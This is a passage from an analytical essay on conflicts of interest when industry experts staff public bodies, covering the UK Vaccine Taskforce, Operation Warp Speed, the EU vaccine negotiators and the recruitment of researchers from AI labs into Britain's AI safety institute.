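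The defenders also chose their evidence selectively. Robert Wood Johnson, who ran the medical supplies company Johnson & Johnson, headed the Smaller War Plants Corporation in 1943. *World War II and the “Crisis” of Small Business* reports that in July he asked an aide to "develop a flow of commendatory comment" from small firms, and that the agency sent Congress a bound volume of 500 grateful letters. The aide also supplied a list of 8,000 companies the agency had helped. When members of the congressional small business committees wrote to those companies, the replies were critical. Congress would have learned more by contacting 200 companies picked at random from the list than from either set of letters, and the same method would have worked for the dollar-a-year men.

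## Audits and sworn evidence: the UK Vaccine Taskforce

Britain's Vaccine Taskforce left better evidence than the wartime boards did. The National Audit Office, which checks government spending for Parliament, studied the taskforce while it was still signing contracts, and the taskforce's leaders later testified to the public inquiry into the pandemic. However, the audit office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020) describes how officials chose vaccines but does not judge whether they got value for money, and the fullest testimony comes from Kate Bingham, who ran the taskforce and has published a book about it.

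### Who came from industry

The taskforce began in the spring of 2020 as a small group of civil servants in the business department. In her witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Bingham recalled that they had little expertise in pharmaceuticals and no close relationships with vaccine companies. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser and a former head of research at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), set up an advisory board of academics and industry experts, which met the team by video every two weeks. On 1 April officials invited Bingham to join. She was a managing partner at SV Health Investors, a venture capital firm that builds and funds biotechnology companies.

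The industry had begun organizing earlier. In February 2020 Steve Bates, chief executive of the BioIndustry Association, a trade body for biotechnology companies, led groups working to develop and manufacture a vaccine. Bingham wrote that these groups were ultimately responsible for scaling up Covid vaccine production in Britain. Her account suggests that the association helped prepare for the taskforce but does not show that it proposed it, since she attributed the taskforce itself to Vallance.

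On 5 May the health secretary, Matt Hancock, asked Bingham on behalf of the prime minister, Boris Johnson, to chair a revised taskforce led by industry experts. She accepted the next day on several conditions, including a direct line to the prime minister, a dedicated budget, a six-month term and the right to approve all communications in advance. The government held no formal open competition for the post. Bingham believes Johnson largely made the choice himself, after officials had reviewed a longer list of names. She had been at university with him, her mother's cousin was married to his sister, and her husband was a Treasury minister, though she says she and Johnson were not very close.

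Bingham confirmed under oath at the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *21 January 2025* (2025) hearing that she took no salary and remained a managing partner at SV. Her position was much like that of an American WOC. Her deputy, Clive Dix, had volunteered on 6 May. Bingham had backed him to lead two biotechnology companies, and he had been executive chairman of the drug discovery company C4X Discovery since 2010, according to his statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). He kept that post while he helped choose the country's vaccines.

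Dix quickly recruited a team from industry to examine the candidate vaccines, partly for their "personal connections and goodwill". Hiring through acquaintances is fast, and people with decades in the business knew whom to call. But the people checking the vaccines belonged to the same professional circle as the people selling them, and Kwak would expect cultural capture in that situation.

Eleven people sat on the steering group that led the taskforce.

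| Member | Background | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| Kate Bingham | Biotechnology investor | Chair |
| Clive Dix | Biotechnology executive | Choosing vaccines |
| Ian McCubbin | Medicines manufacturing | Scaling up production |
| Steve Bates | BioIndustry Association | Industry advice |
| Nick Elliott | Military, Network Rail, Ministry of Defence | Director general |
| Maddy McTernan | UK Government Investments | Negotiating contracts |
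| Ruth Todd | Ministry of Defence | Project management, security |
| Divya Chadha Manek | National Institute for Health Research | Clinical trials |
| Tim Colley | Diplomacy | International relations |
| Dan Osgood | Business department | Business cases |
| Jonathan Van-Tam | Deputy chief medical officer | Link to the health department |

Four of the eleven came straight from industry, and they led the choosing and making of vaccines. People from public bodies negotiated the contracts and wrote the business cases. The auditors counted the equivalent of 201.7 full-time staff across the taskforce in late 2020, and 79.9 of them, or 40 percent, came from outside the civil service. That group included contractors as well as industry specialists, so the industry share was below 40 percent. The comparable figure for the War Production Board in 1944 was about 4 percent, clerks included.

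### From 190 candidates to a contract with Pfizer

When Bingham arrived in May, officials had given the survey of possible vaccines to a management consultancy that, by her account, had no specialist knowledge of the field. She told Elliott that the work needed people with the right expertise and relationships, and Dix's team took it over. The practical alternative to borrowing people from industry was therefore to pay a consultancy that would probably have had to ask the industry for advice.

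In April 2020 the business department identified about 190 vaccines in development worldwide. It discarded any that could not begin clinical trials that year, which left about 50. It cut these to 23 by considering what immune response each might produce and whether the company could deliver what it promised. The taskforce gave priority to 12 for detailed checks on trial data and plans for large-scale manufacturing. The department then opened commercial negotiations with six companies and kept talking to others. A generalist could have applied the first test, but the others needed experience. Someone who had never seen a factory fail to make tens of millions of doses, for example, would struggle to assess a company's promise to do so.

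Industry experience also helped the government see why it should buy several vaccines before anyone knew which would work. Bingham had spent thirty years investing in experimental drugs, most of which fail, and she thought few people in government understood how poor the odds were. Experts told her that a vaccine already in clinical trials had about a 15 percent chance of working, and one at an earlier stage 10 percent or less. If each vaccine has a 15 percent chance and the results are independent, the chance that at least one works is about 56 percent with five vaccines and 86 percent with twelve. The true figures would be lower, since vaccines of the same type tend to fail together. In June the department put the chance of developing a vaccine, delivering it on schedule and successfully deploying it at between 26 and 77 percent.

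Johnson had told her he hoped the first successful vaccine would "have a British flag on it". She answered that her job was to find a safe and effective vaccine wherever it came from. Dix's team recommended which vaccines to buy and outlined the scope of each deal, and McTernan then negotiated it with the help of outside lawyers. The department signed the contract with Pfizer and BioNTech for 40 million doses in October 2020.

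By 8 December the Taskforce had five contracts covering 267 million doses, at an expected cost of £2.9 billion, or about £11 a dose. It had expected to spend up to £294 million on each vaccine and was paying nearly twice that on average. It had agreed to pay £914 million before the regulator approved anything, and only one contract provided for a full refund if the vaccine was not approved. Four of the five set no limit on what the government might owe if people harmed by a vaccine successfully sued its maker. Such terms could reflect bias, but honest negotiators might also have accepted them because every government wanted the same few products. The auditors did not publish individual prices, saying this could harm later negotiations, so their report does not show whether any one company did especially well.

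Ministers made the final decisions. Any investment above £150 million had to pass the department's investment committee and a panel of four ministers from the business and health departments, the Treasury and the Cabinet Office. The panel met six times by 8 December and approved every vaccine contract. Because the taskforce wanted quick answers, officials shortened the process from four weeks to between seven and nine days, as they had already done for projects connected with Brexit. The faster decisions came from changes to Whitehall's procedures, not from expertise in vaccines.

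Each proposal still needed a full business case, so ministers may have approved them all because they were good. They may also have known too little about vaccines to disagree. The second explanation has some support, because the department did not score the candidates on a common scale. The auditors thought this made it harder to compare how the department had selected each one. Officials replied that information arrived at different times and ministers had to decide as it came in. That is a fair reason, but without scores it is also harder to check afterward whether an expert favored a company he knew.

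The choices turned out well. Within a year of the country's first case, the regulator had authorized three of the five vaccines under contract. If each vaccine had a 15 percent chance of success, the expected number of successes would have been less than one. The experts may have chosen skillfully, or Covid vaccines may have been easier to make than past experience suggested.

It is harder to say how much time the industry people saved. Britain began vaccinating on 8 December, six days after its regulator approved the Pfizer vaccine and before any other European country. Baroness Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, listed the taskforce in *Module 4 Chair’s Statement* as one of several causes of that success, along with decades of earlier research, Britain's strength in clinical trials, the government's willingness to pay in advance and the regulator's new methods. Officials had also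 recognized one of the main problems before Bingham was appointed. A slide for the cabinet secretary dated 16 April, which counsel displayed at the inquiry's *20 January 2025* (2025) hearing, stated that the country did not have enough capacity to manufacture vaccines.

The business department estimated the benefits of its vaccine work at between £11 billion and £231 billion, excluding wider health and social benefits. If the lowest figure were spread evenly over a year, saving a single month could have been worth about £900 million, about ten times the taskforce's expected running cost of £91 million up to 2022–23.

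The experience of the Antivirals Taskforce, which bought drugs for people already infected, suggests that money mattered as well as staff. At the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *31 January 2025* (2025) hearing, counsel for Clinically Vulnerable Families recalled that a witness had described the vaccine budget as almost unlimited. Antivirals had no overall budget, so the taskforce needed specific Treasury approval to buy them, and Treasury officials questioned the clinical case. The taskforce eventually secured two oral drugs.

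The Vaccine Taskforce also lacked some knowledge that the health service had. After changes to the taskforce in June 2020, Public Health England warned that people with experience of running vaccination campaigns did not always have a place on its senior boards. Public Health England and the NHS did not have regular senior representation on the program's main board until September. That experience was important for the Pfizer vaccine, which came in packs of 975 doses, needed storage at between −80°C and −60°C and lasted only five days after thawing, so it was difficult to take to a small care home.

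### How the taskforce handled conflicts of interest

Officials examined Bingham's interests before confirming her appointment. Karen Perry of the health department reviewed her work for companies and SV's funds, and the Cabinet Office approved the result. Bingham filled in a declaration for the business department and updated it while in office. She also left several boards and committees, partly to free up time. The process barred her from cases that named SV, her own firm, and SV agreed that none of its funds would invest in Covid vaccine companies while she was at the taskforce. She called the process "thorough and impressive".

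SV managed International Biotechnology Trust, a fund traded on the stock market, and stopped it from buying or selling vaccine shares during 2020 and for twelve months after Bingham left. Vaccine companies made up a substantial part of the biotechnology index at the time, so the trust could not adjust its holdings to keep pace with the index. Bingham said this could have cost its investors money. The freeze prevented the trust from trading on anything she had learned, but it was not divestment, because the trust had to keep any vaccine shares it already owned. Unlike Hogarth, who had only his own shares to sell, Bingham could hardly sell a public fund's holdings because of her new job.

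A check on shareholdings also does not cover ordinary business relationships. SV had created two neuroscience companies from GSK's assets. GSK and its French partner Sanofi later reached a non-binding agreement with the British government to supply a vaccine. A venture capitalist who builds drug companies is likely to want to deal with large pharmaceutical firms again, whether or not she owns their shares. Nothing in the auditors' findings or her statement suggests that this interest affected a decision.

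As far as Bingham knew, everyone in the taskforce went through the same review, and nobody was involved with a Covid vaccine company. The second claim is true only in a narrow sense, since Bates headed an association that represents companies in the field. Bingham also could not recall any code of conduct for her role beyond the rules on conflicts of interest.

Vallance's shares attracted more attention. In September 2020 the Daily Telegraph reported that he held GSK shares worth about £600,000 from his time at the company. The government replied that it had taken steps to manage his interests when he joined, and that ministers made the commercial decisions on vaccines without his input. He was in effect recused from the contracts, although he had set up the taskforce and chaired its advisory board. Dix told the inquiry about a failed attempt during the pandemic to arrange for GSK to produce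 Covid vaccines in Britain, according to the Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice's *Closing Submissions For Module 4* (2025). That failure is weak evidence against favoritism, because GSK may have been reluctant.

### The newspaper allegations of November 2020

The Sunday Times published two critical stories about Bingham in November 2020. The first reported that she had shown American investors slides about the vaccines Britain was pursuing at an online conference that charged for entry, and that the slides were officially marked as sensitive. The business department replied that officials had known about the talk and that experts could have worked out most of its content themselves. Bingham told MPs that the story was inaccurate. By then the government had publicly announced deals covering six vaccines, which limited what a list could reveal, but a hint about which ones the taskforce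 thought most promising could still have been valuable to a trader.

The second story was that the taskforce had spent about £670,000 on public relations consultants. The government defended this as temporary specialist help hired under normal public-sector rules. The sum was less than 1 percent of the taskforce's running costs. Some publicity was part of the job, because Bingham's goals for the taskforce included informing Parliament and commentators about vaccines, and the clinical trials needed volunteers. About 350,000 people joined a national registry of volunteers. But this does not show that the consultants were good value. Bingham's right to approve all communications also gave her unusual control over how the taskforce presented itself.

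Neither story alleged that a private interest had changed which vaccine the government bought. The National Audit Office's main findings, published that December, cover neither the investor talk nor the consultants. The auditors did find that responsibility within the taskforce was unclear. Bingham reported to the prime minister and was not accountable to either the business or the health department. The senior official who answered for the taskforce's performance did not have an agreed list of responsibilities until November 2020, when the department had already signed four of the five contracts. The business secretary answered to Parliament for the money throughout, although the taskforce's chair did not report to him.

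### What remained when the experts left

Bingham's term as chair ended in December 2020, and Dix replaced her until April 2021. Around the time Bingham left, the taskforce drew up advice for ministers headed "Recommendations not for publication", which the inquiry later released as the Vaccines Taskforce's *VTF Recommendations* (2025). The advice proposed a permanent National Vaccines Agency to coordinate vaccine manufacturing, clinical trials and supplies, and to maintain the government's relationship with the industry. The agency would sit under the business department and have an independent and "industrially experienced" chairman.

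The proposal would have kept people like those who wrote it in charge, but the reasons for it were sound. The taskforce warned that its pace would be difficult to repeat in peacetime. Pfizer and Moderna had sold Britain vaccines but had not made them there, and the taskforce did not expect them to start. Britain also could not fill enough vials for a pandemic, and a sterile plant without regular orders cannot easily keep its staff trained. The taskforce recommended finding companies that could provide extra capacity in an emergency. Even with a permanent agency, the government would still have depended on private manufacturers, but it would have identified them in advance.

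Ministers did not create the agency. The taskforce had always been a temporary unit, as the government science official Alexandra Jones explained in her statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), and in 2022 the government divided its functions between the UK Health Security Agency and the business department. The BMJ reported that Jenny Harries, the head of the Health Security Agency, told MPs in February 2024 that she had not previously seen the taskforce's recommendations, which were its main advice on how to prepare for the next pandemic. She thought parts of them could be taken forward. The recommendations were confidential, and her agency did not exist when the taskforce wrote them. McCubbin testified at the same session, and the notice in UK Parliament's *SITC evidence* described him as a former industry adviser.

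The government also abandoned a vaccine factory that it had meant to keep. In 2020 it committed £93 million to finish the Vaccine Manufacturing and Innovation Centre early and expand its role, so that the centre could mass-produce two Covid vaccines. It expected the centre to be fully operational in the first quarter of 2022. According to Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice, Dix criticized the project's failure in his evidence to the inquiry in January 2025. He wanted the state to have more capacity of its own, which does not fit the fear that borrowed executives will leave the state reliant on their firms.

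The inquiry published its findings on vaccines in the *Module 4 Report* (Hallett, 2026) on 16 April 2026. In her accompanying statement, Hallett praised the taskforce's work, recommended a panel of pharmaceutical experts to oversee Britain's readiness to develop, buy and manufacture vaccines and drugs, and said the government should maintain its close links with industry and universities. The statement does not discuss conflicts of interest. A standing panel would raise them again, since its members would presumably come from the same companies, but officials would have time to examine each member's interests before an emergency. The Department of Health and Social Care's *UK government response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 4 report* (2026) set out what the government had done about her five recommendations and where it planned further action. It was published on 16 October 2026, nearly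 six years after the taskforce had asked for a permanent agency.

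## Contracts and ethics complaints: Operation Warp Speed and the EU vaccine negotiators

Like Britain's taskforce, Operation Warp Speed gave a biotechnology investor the leading role in choosing vaccines. Moncef Slaoui had worked for GSK for 29 years and run its vaccine business, and by 2020 he was a partner at the venture capital firm Medicxi. He also sat on the board of Moderna, whose vaccine was among the first to reach clinical trials. Reporters, campaigners and members of Congress forced the release of many of the documents on his appointment, which cover his financial holdings in detail but include very little about what he said in meetings.

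### From Moderna's board to the government

On 16 April 2020 the federal government committed roughly half a billion dollars to Moderna's vaccine, and the company's share price jumped. KFF Health News' *How Pharma Money Colors Operation Warp Speed's Quest to Defeat COVID* reports that thirteen days later Moderna awarded Slaoui options to buy 18,270 shares, on top of the 137,168 options he had accumulated since 2018. Slaoui said that the health secretary, Alex Azar, first offered him the government job on 6 May, and that he lost the April options when he left Moderna's board. The health department declined to confirm the dates. If the dates are right, he had no official role when the government committed the money or when Moderna awarded the options.

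President Trump announced the appointment on 15 May, and Slaoui resigned from Moderna's board the same day. His co-leader was General Gustave Perna, who ran the army's supply command.

### Why he became a contractor

The health department obtained Slaoui's services through Advanced Decision Vectors, a consulting firm in Virginia, rather than putting him on its staff. His reported pay was $1, like that of the dollar-a-year men, but the contract, which took effect on 18 May, listed a lump sum of $1,000 plus food, lodging and coach-class travel, according to NPR's *After Months Of Questions, A Key Operation Warp Speed Adviser's Contract Emerges* (2020). The department replied that he would never bill for the $1,000 and would donate it to medical research if the firm had to pay him.

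His status as a contractor mattered much more than his pay, because it exempted him from the conflict-of-interest and disclosure rules that apply to federal employees. Section 208 of the criminal code forbids employees to take part in matters in which they have a financial interest. The ban covers advice and recommendations as well as decisions, as Warren, Blumenthal and Jayapal (2020), three Democratic members of Congress, pointed out in an August letter. An employee with GSK shares could not have avoided it by leaving the final decision on GSK to someone else. He would have had to disclose his holdings, and to sell the shares, stay out of GSK matters or obtain a waiver.

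In return, a contractor may not perform "inherently governmental functions", such as committing the United States to a purchase. The department therefore had to maintain that Slaoui only advised. It told Congress in July that he would make no decisions on licenses, grants or contracts, and later explained that a board including the health and defense secretaries approved investments every week. In an October interview Slaoui agreed that he was not a decision-maker but said he had "significant influence". He also said that before taking the job he had asked to be "empowered with no interference", a remark Warren and colleagues quoted back to him. Section 208 covers advice, presumably because a respected adviser can settle a question without having formal authority over it.

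The government could have employed Slaoui differently. Public Citizen (2020), a consumer advocacy group, argued that he belonged in the category of special government employee, which Congress created for temporary outside experts. These employees may serve unpaid and keep their outside income, but they must disclose their finances and obey section 208 unless an official waives it in writing. Appointing him this way might have taken little time, but an official would have had to justify, on the record, letting a man with about $10 million in GSK shares advise on GSK. Slaoui had already said that he could not take the job if he had to sell the shares, so the department had to accept his terms or find someone else.

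Sarah Arbes, an assistant secretary at the department, defended the choice in a letter to the House of Representatives, writing that it was "virtually impossible" to find qualified people with no financial interest in companies that make vaccines and drugs. Franklin Turner, a lawyer who specializes in government contracts, told NPR that the agreement had standard protections and was probably quicker than the usual ethics review. Arbes was probably right that most experts had interests of some kind, but that does not explain why the public could not see them.

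### What he sold, kept and promised to give away

Slaoui sold his Moderna holding on 20 May, according to the department. KFF Health News estimated that the options were worth about $7 million on the eve of his appointment, rose to $9.1 million on 18 May after Moderna announced good early trial results, and were worth $8 million on the day of the sale. He promised to give cancer research whatever the holding had gained since 14 May, about $1 million by KFF's estimates. The Hill's *Trump vaccine czar will not be required to disclose pharma ties* put the holding at about $10 million and ProPublica at $12 million, probably because they did not subtract the cost of exercising the options. Nobody outside the government could check the sale, because he had already left Moderna's board and did not have to report it to the SEC, and the department would not release proof.

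Slaoui kept his GSK shares, which he called his retirement. Public Citizen cited an estimate of about 240,000 shares and KFF Health News found nearly 500,000, but these may be the same holding, since each GSK share traded in New York represents two traded in London. Slaoui had also listed securities in Lonza, a Swiss company that had agreed to manufacture Moderna's vaccine. The Lonza securities became public only in September, through a letter from Clyburn (2020), the Democrat who chaired the House inquiry into the pandemic response. Two days later the department told Clyburn that Slaoui had left Lonza's board before receiving any equity. That account is hard to reconcile with the statement Slaoui had signed in May.

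HHS's *Financial Holdings and Non-Disclosure Statement* (2020), the form for all advisers the department hired through the firm, sets out the terms he accepted. Advisers had 48 hours to leave the boards of companies working on Covid products, and they could not buy more pharmaceutical shares. They also had to give the National Institutes of Health any gain on their listed shares beyond that of a drug-industry fund. If a $10 million holding rose to $12.5 million while the fund rose 10 percent, the adviser would keep $1 million, matching the fund's gain, and donate the other $1.5 million. Advisers could also keep their dividends.

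Read literally, the form subtracts the $1 million of expected growth from the final value but not the original $10 million, so the donation would instead be $11.5 million, which nobody can have intended. Jacob Frenkel, a former SEC lawyer, told KFF Health News that the agreement was poorly drafted, partly because it left out stock options.

Clyburn called the pledge "toothless" because an adviser could put off the donation until both he and his spouse had died. Slaoui was 61 and his wife was 50. The pledge also did not cover any gain after he left the government, even if it came from a decision made while he was there.

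The program could have done little to raise the value of his GSK shares. GSK was worth around $100 billion in 2020, and in July the program committed up to $2.1 billion to a vaccine that GSK was developing with Sanofi. If all of that had been profit for GSK, it would have raised the company's value by about 2 percent and a $10 million holding by about $200,000. The real effect must have been much smaller. His Moderna options gained about $2 million in four days, so he had sold the holding that the program's decisions could affect most. He may also have felt loyal to GSK after 29 years there, but selling the shares would not have removed that.

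### Three more advisers from drug companies

The same consulting firm supplied three other advisers. Carlo de Notaristefani, a former senior executive at Teva, oversaw vaccine manufacturing, and two former Pfizer employees, William Erhardt and Rachel Harrigan, worked on treatments. The firm's contract had reached $1.4 million by November 2020.

De Notaristefani owned 665,799 Teva shares in March 2020. He had stepped down the previous October but was due to stay with Teva until the end of June, and he was working for Warp Speed by May. If he stayed as planned, he briefly worked for Teva while advising the government. Teva made hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that Trump promoted for Covid on scant evidence, but the company received no Warp Speed money.

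Erhardt and Harrigan both had holdings in Pfizer, and Erhardt also listed Incyte and PhaseBio, which were testing possible Covid treatments. The department exempted these holdings from the donation pledge. Clyburn objected that officials had wrongly certified the companies as having nothing to do with Covid products, because Pfizer had been developing a vaccine since March. He left out the other half of the certification sentence, which, at least in de Notaristefani's form, allows an exemption for companies "otherwise not related to my performance of work". Officials may have reasoned that Pfizer's vaccine was irrelevant to advisers on treatments. That reasoning would not justify exempting Incyte and PhaseBio, whose drugs were in Erhardt's own field.

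### What happened to the complaints

Public Citizen and another campaign group, Lower Drug Prices Now, complained to the department's inspector general on 28 May. The inspector general's office did not investigate whether Slaoui's shares had affected any decision. It replied on 13 July that special government employees may serve for only 130 days and that Slaoui would probably serve for more than 200. The office was therefore "not in a position" to call the department's choice of another arrangement unreasonable, according to The New York Times' *Chief Vaccine Scientist Will Not Be Forced to Disclose Pharmaceutical Stocks* (2020).

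Someone who works for the government too long to count as a temporary employee would normally be a regular one, under stricter rules. Under this reasoning, Slaoui's long service instead became a reason to leave him outside both categories. In *Second Request, Employment Status of Moncef Slaoui*, Holman and Jorge asked the inspector general to consider whether he was a regular employee. The inspector general's office had already written on 31 July that it could not reclassify anybody and had suggested trying the department's personnel and ethics officials, according to Public Citizen's *HHS Feels Heat on Vaccine Development Conflicts of Interest*. The department's ethics officers had cleared him by then, citing his contractor status, the subject of the complaint, as one reason he was in compliance.

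Congress did not get much further. Clyburn's staff asked the consulting firm for documents in August, received 18 pages and threatened a subpoena. Warren, Blumenthal and Jayapal proposed a law to make advisers like Slaoui publish their financial interests. In late October Senator Warren's office (2020) released a letter asking the inspector general of another agency, the General Services Administration, to review the contract. Democrats led these efforts in an election year, and the White House dismissed the October letters as politically motivated, but the department's own forms recorded the shares and the exemptions.

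Peter Marks, who devised Warp Speed and headed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) office that approves vaccines, left the program partly because of what he saw as Slaoui's possible conflicts of interest, officials told The New York Times. The program lost his advice, but his departure also separated the people buying vaccines more clearly from the people judging them.

### The contracts beside the shareholdings

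By mid-August the government had ordered 100 million doses from each of the suppliers below. The price per dose includes development funding as well as the purchase.

| Supplier | Commitment | Per dose | Advisers' known interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderna | About $2.5 billion | $25 | Slaoui's options, sold in May |
| Sanofi and GSK | Up to $2.1 billion | $21 | Slaoui's GSK shares, about $10 million |
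| Pfizer | $1.95 billion | $19.50 | Erhardt and Harrigan, value unknown |
| Novavax | $1.6 billion | $16 | None reported |

Critics stressed that the Sanofi and GSK award was the largest single vaccine contract at the time. Its price per dose was in the middle of the range, but the comparison is rough because Pfizer took no federal development money and the other vaccines were at different stages. Two other facts also count against favoritism. Sanofi and GSK had joined forces in April, before Slaoui's appointment, and the program deliberately chose vaccines that work in different ways, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by Congress's auditors. Many impartial selectors would have included a vaccine made from a viral protein and boosted by one of GSK's ingredients.

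Sanofi and GSK announced in December that their vaccine produced too weak a response in older people, and it came too late for the emergency. This does not prove that anyone favored the companies, because when a buyer backs several unproven products, some good choices will fail. Novavax's vaccine also arrived late, and no adviser is known to have owned shares in that company.

The signatures on the contracts also don't show whether Slaoui influenced the purchase of GSK's ingredient. U.S. Army Contracting Command bought it on behalf of a health agency and a defense program office, so he had no need to sign anything, whether or not he had pressed for the purchase. To detect his influence, an investigator would need the scientific reviews of the companies that the program turned down and notes of who argued for which company. Share records can show that he had a conflict of interest, but neither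 they nor the outcome can show that he acted on it.

### Scientists, soldiers and the regulator

Slaoui's side of the program chose vaccines and worked with companies on their trials. Companies overlapped trial phases that normally run one after another, and they began large-scale production before they knew whether the vaccines worked. The federal government took on much of the financial risk. Moderna began its final trial on 27 July, ten weeks after Slaoui's appointment, but it had been testing the vaccine on people since March, and the government had committed about half of Moderna's development money before he arrived. Pfizer refused development money and still finished a week ahead of Moderna, although a $1.95 billion government order guaranteed it a buyer.

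The army gave the program powers that no drug executive has. The Army Corps of Engineers supervised construction at vaccine plants. Like the wartime boards, the program could also put a factory's orders ahead of other customers'. FDAnews, citing the auditors' findings, reported that one plant was waiting four to twelve weeks for materials that used to arrive within a week, and that by December the two departments had given priority to 18 supply contracts for vaccine companies. Citeline's *How Operation Warp Speed Helps Clear Obstacles To COVID-19 Vaccine Production* reports that military workers also filled quality-control jobs at manufacturers.

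The FDA could refuse to authorize a vaccine, and in October it told companies to follow at least half of their volunteers for two months after the last dose. This rule made authorization before the November election practically impossible, and the White House resisted it. The FDA authorized Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's on 18 December. GSK's vaccine would have needed the same review, which limited the harm Slaoui's conflict of interest could do.

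Distribution fell behind the plan. Azar had predicted in November that about 40 million doses would be ready by the end of the year. The government had distributed only about 12 million by then, and hospitals and pharmacies had given fewer than 3 million. Perna apologized to the states in December for promising them more doses than he could send. State health departments, which the program's leaders did not control, had to do much of the remaining work.

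For these reasons, it is hard to say how many months Slaoui himself saved. His experience may have mattered most in May and June, when the program was deciding which vaccines to back and few officials had developed a vaccine. By the autumn, the timetable depended mainly on how fast trial volunteers caught the disease, which no adviser could speed up.

### The European negotiators

The public could not easily find out who was negotiating for the European Union. The European Commission bought vaccines for all 27 member states, with a joint negotiating team from seven of them. Sweden's member was Richard Bergström, whom the government had appointed vaccine coordinator in June 2020. Until 2016 he had been director general of the European drug industry's main association, which represents the large companies that were selling the vaccines.

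Campaigners and left-wing members of the European Parliament objected that the industry's former chief lobbyist was now negotiating for the buyers. He had left that job nearly four years earlier, and he had worked for a trade association, not a single company. The likelier danger was cultural capture, meaning that he might still share the industry's outlook. But he also knew how drug companies set prices, which few of the officials beside him did.

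The Commission answered that every negotiator had signed a declaration denying any conflict of interest, but it withheld their names to protect their privacy. Some members of the European Parliament sued. In July 2024 the EU's General Court ruled for them on this point, reasoning that nobody could check the declarations without knowing who had signed them. The Commission appealed.

The contract terms are some evidence that the EU team as a whole was not lenient toward the industry. In December 2020 a Belgian minister, Eva De Bleeker, briefly posted the EU's confidential prices on Twitter. Pfizer's was €12 a dose, or nearly $15, compared with the $19.50 that the United States had agreed to pay. The manufacturers also remained legally liable for their vaccines in Europe, though governments agreed to cover some of the costs of claims, while American law gave them near-total immunity. But the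 EU bought later than the United States, and it may have paid less partly because it accepted later delivery.

In September 2022, the European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's spending, reported that the EU had started buying vaccines later than Britain and the United States but had eventually secured enough doses, through contracts worth about €71 billion. It also criticized the Commission for not reviewing its own performance as a buyer.

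The auditors' sharpest criticism concerned the largest contract, signed in May 2021 for up to 1.8 billion doses from Pfizer and BioNTech. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had conducted the preliminary negotiations herself that March, without the joint team. The auditors asked for records of those talks, including which experts had advised her, but the Commission gave them none. They therefore could not find out whose advice the EU had followed, whereas Bergström's team had rules on who took part and declarations that could be checked.

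## Public records: who has staffed the AI safety institutes

The European Commission would not name its vaccine negotiators. In Britain, anyone can look up which AI companies Ian Hogarth had invested in when he became chair of the country's AI institute, because a code of conduct for members of public boards obliged him to declare them. Most of the people who test the models do not sit on a public board, and outsiders learn about them from press announcements, interviews and their own blog posts. These usually show where someone used to work, but hardly ever whether they still own shares there.

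### The British institute's recruits

In February 2024 the institute had 24 researchers and aimed to triple that number by the end of the year, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher*. The New York Times counted roughly 100 employees in May 2026, but that figure covers all staff, so it doesn't show whether the institute ever reached its target of 72 researchers. The employees came from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and some had been weapons inspectors or public health researchers. The newspaper didn't say how many came from each background, but the careers of some of the better-known employees are public.

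| Person | Earlier career | Post at the institute |
|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Technology investor | Chair |
| Geoffrey Irving | Google Brain, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Research director, then chief scientist |
| Jade Leung | OpenAI | Chief technology officer |
| Chris Summerfield | University of Oxford, Google DeepMind | Research director |
| Adam Beaumont | GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency | Interim director |
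| Xander Davies | Harvard student | Head of a team that attacks models to find weaknesses |
| Antony Declercq | Government work on digital regulation | Head of institutional strategy |

Irving and Leung led technical work, while Beaumont, a career intelligence official, ran the organization. The Vaccine Taskforce had divided its work in a similar way, with people from industry choosing the vaccines and public servants handling the contracts. By the end of November 2026 the institute had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, whose names are on the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

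The table is a biased sample, because ministers announce hires from DeepMind but seldom announce hires from the Treasury. The labs' share of the whole staff is probably much smaller than their share of the table. University and lab backgrounds can also overlap, as with Summerfield, who had worked at both.

The British institute's budget does not fully explain its £145,000 cap (about $195,000) on pay below the senior leaders. Paying all 100 employees the maximum would cost about $20 million a year. The American center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which puts the British budget at around $80 million. The institute could afford to pay twenty specialists twice the maximum, but it could not match the labs for everybody, because a hundred packages of $2 million would cost $200 million.

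The ceiling is therefore hardest on the senior researchers the institute most wants. Davies, who was 25 in 2026, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco after Harvard. People at his stage have fewer unvested shares and smaller mortgages to consider. Some of his colleagues call their time there a "tour of duty", which suggests that they expect to leave.

### The recruits' case for joining

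Irving gives one of the fullest explanations for joining in *Why I joined AISI*, written in his first year there. He thought that research on making AI safe was advancing too slowly, and that every existing approach still had important steps left before anyone could rely on it. He believed that most people at the labs meant well, but that competition pushed them to favor speed over caution. He thought governments could help the companies coordinate on safer choices, and that very few senior researchers were working on the technical side of that problem.

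His other reason was more personal. Safety research inside a lab also speeds up AI in general, because a better-behaved model is a more useful product. Irving believed the benefits outweighed this drawback in many cases, but he found the arguments "uneasy to live in day to day". He asked many people for advice, and all but one thought the institute was the better choice. Their agreement is weak evidence because people usually consult friends who share their concerns, and because the essay ends with an invitation to apply for jobs.

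Irving argued that he could do more good in government, whereas Donald Nelson claimed that the government couldn't manage without men from industry. An episode Irving describes in *Reflections on AISI* is better evidence of the government's need. Within days of his arrival in April 2024, officials asked him to check that the wording of the Seoul Commitments, a set of voluntary safety promises by AI companies, was technically correct. A generalist would have needed someone at a lab to explain which promises were meaningful.

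But Google was among the companies that signed the Seoul text, and Irving had left Google DeepMind only the previous December. The wartime boards barred an executive from matters that directly affected his own company but let him help write rules for the whole industry, and the Seoul text fell into the second category. Nothing suggests he softened it. He had given up a lab career because he thought the labs moved too fast, and he later wrote that "a dose of groupthink" had narrowed their safety research.

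### The critics' case

In October 2023 The Citizens, a British campaign group, examined advisers to the Frontier AI Taskforce, as the institute was then called, and found it "riddled with conflicts of interest to Big Tech and government". The group thought the large companies benefited from talk of a distant apocalypse because it distracted the public from biased algorithms, disinformation and the companies' growing monopolies. It also thought the taskforce had chosen advisers who already shared this apocalyptic outlook.

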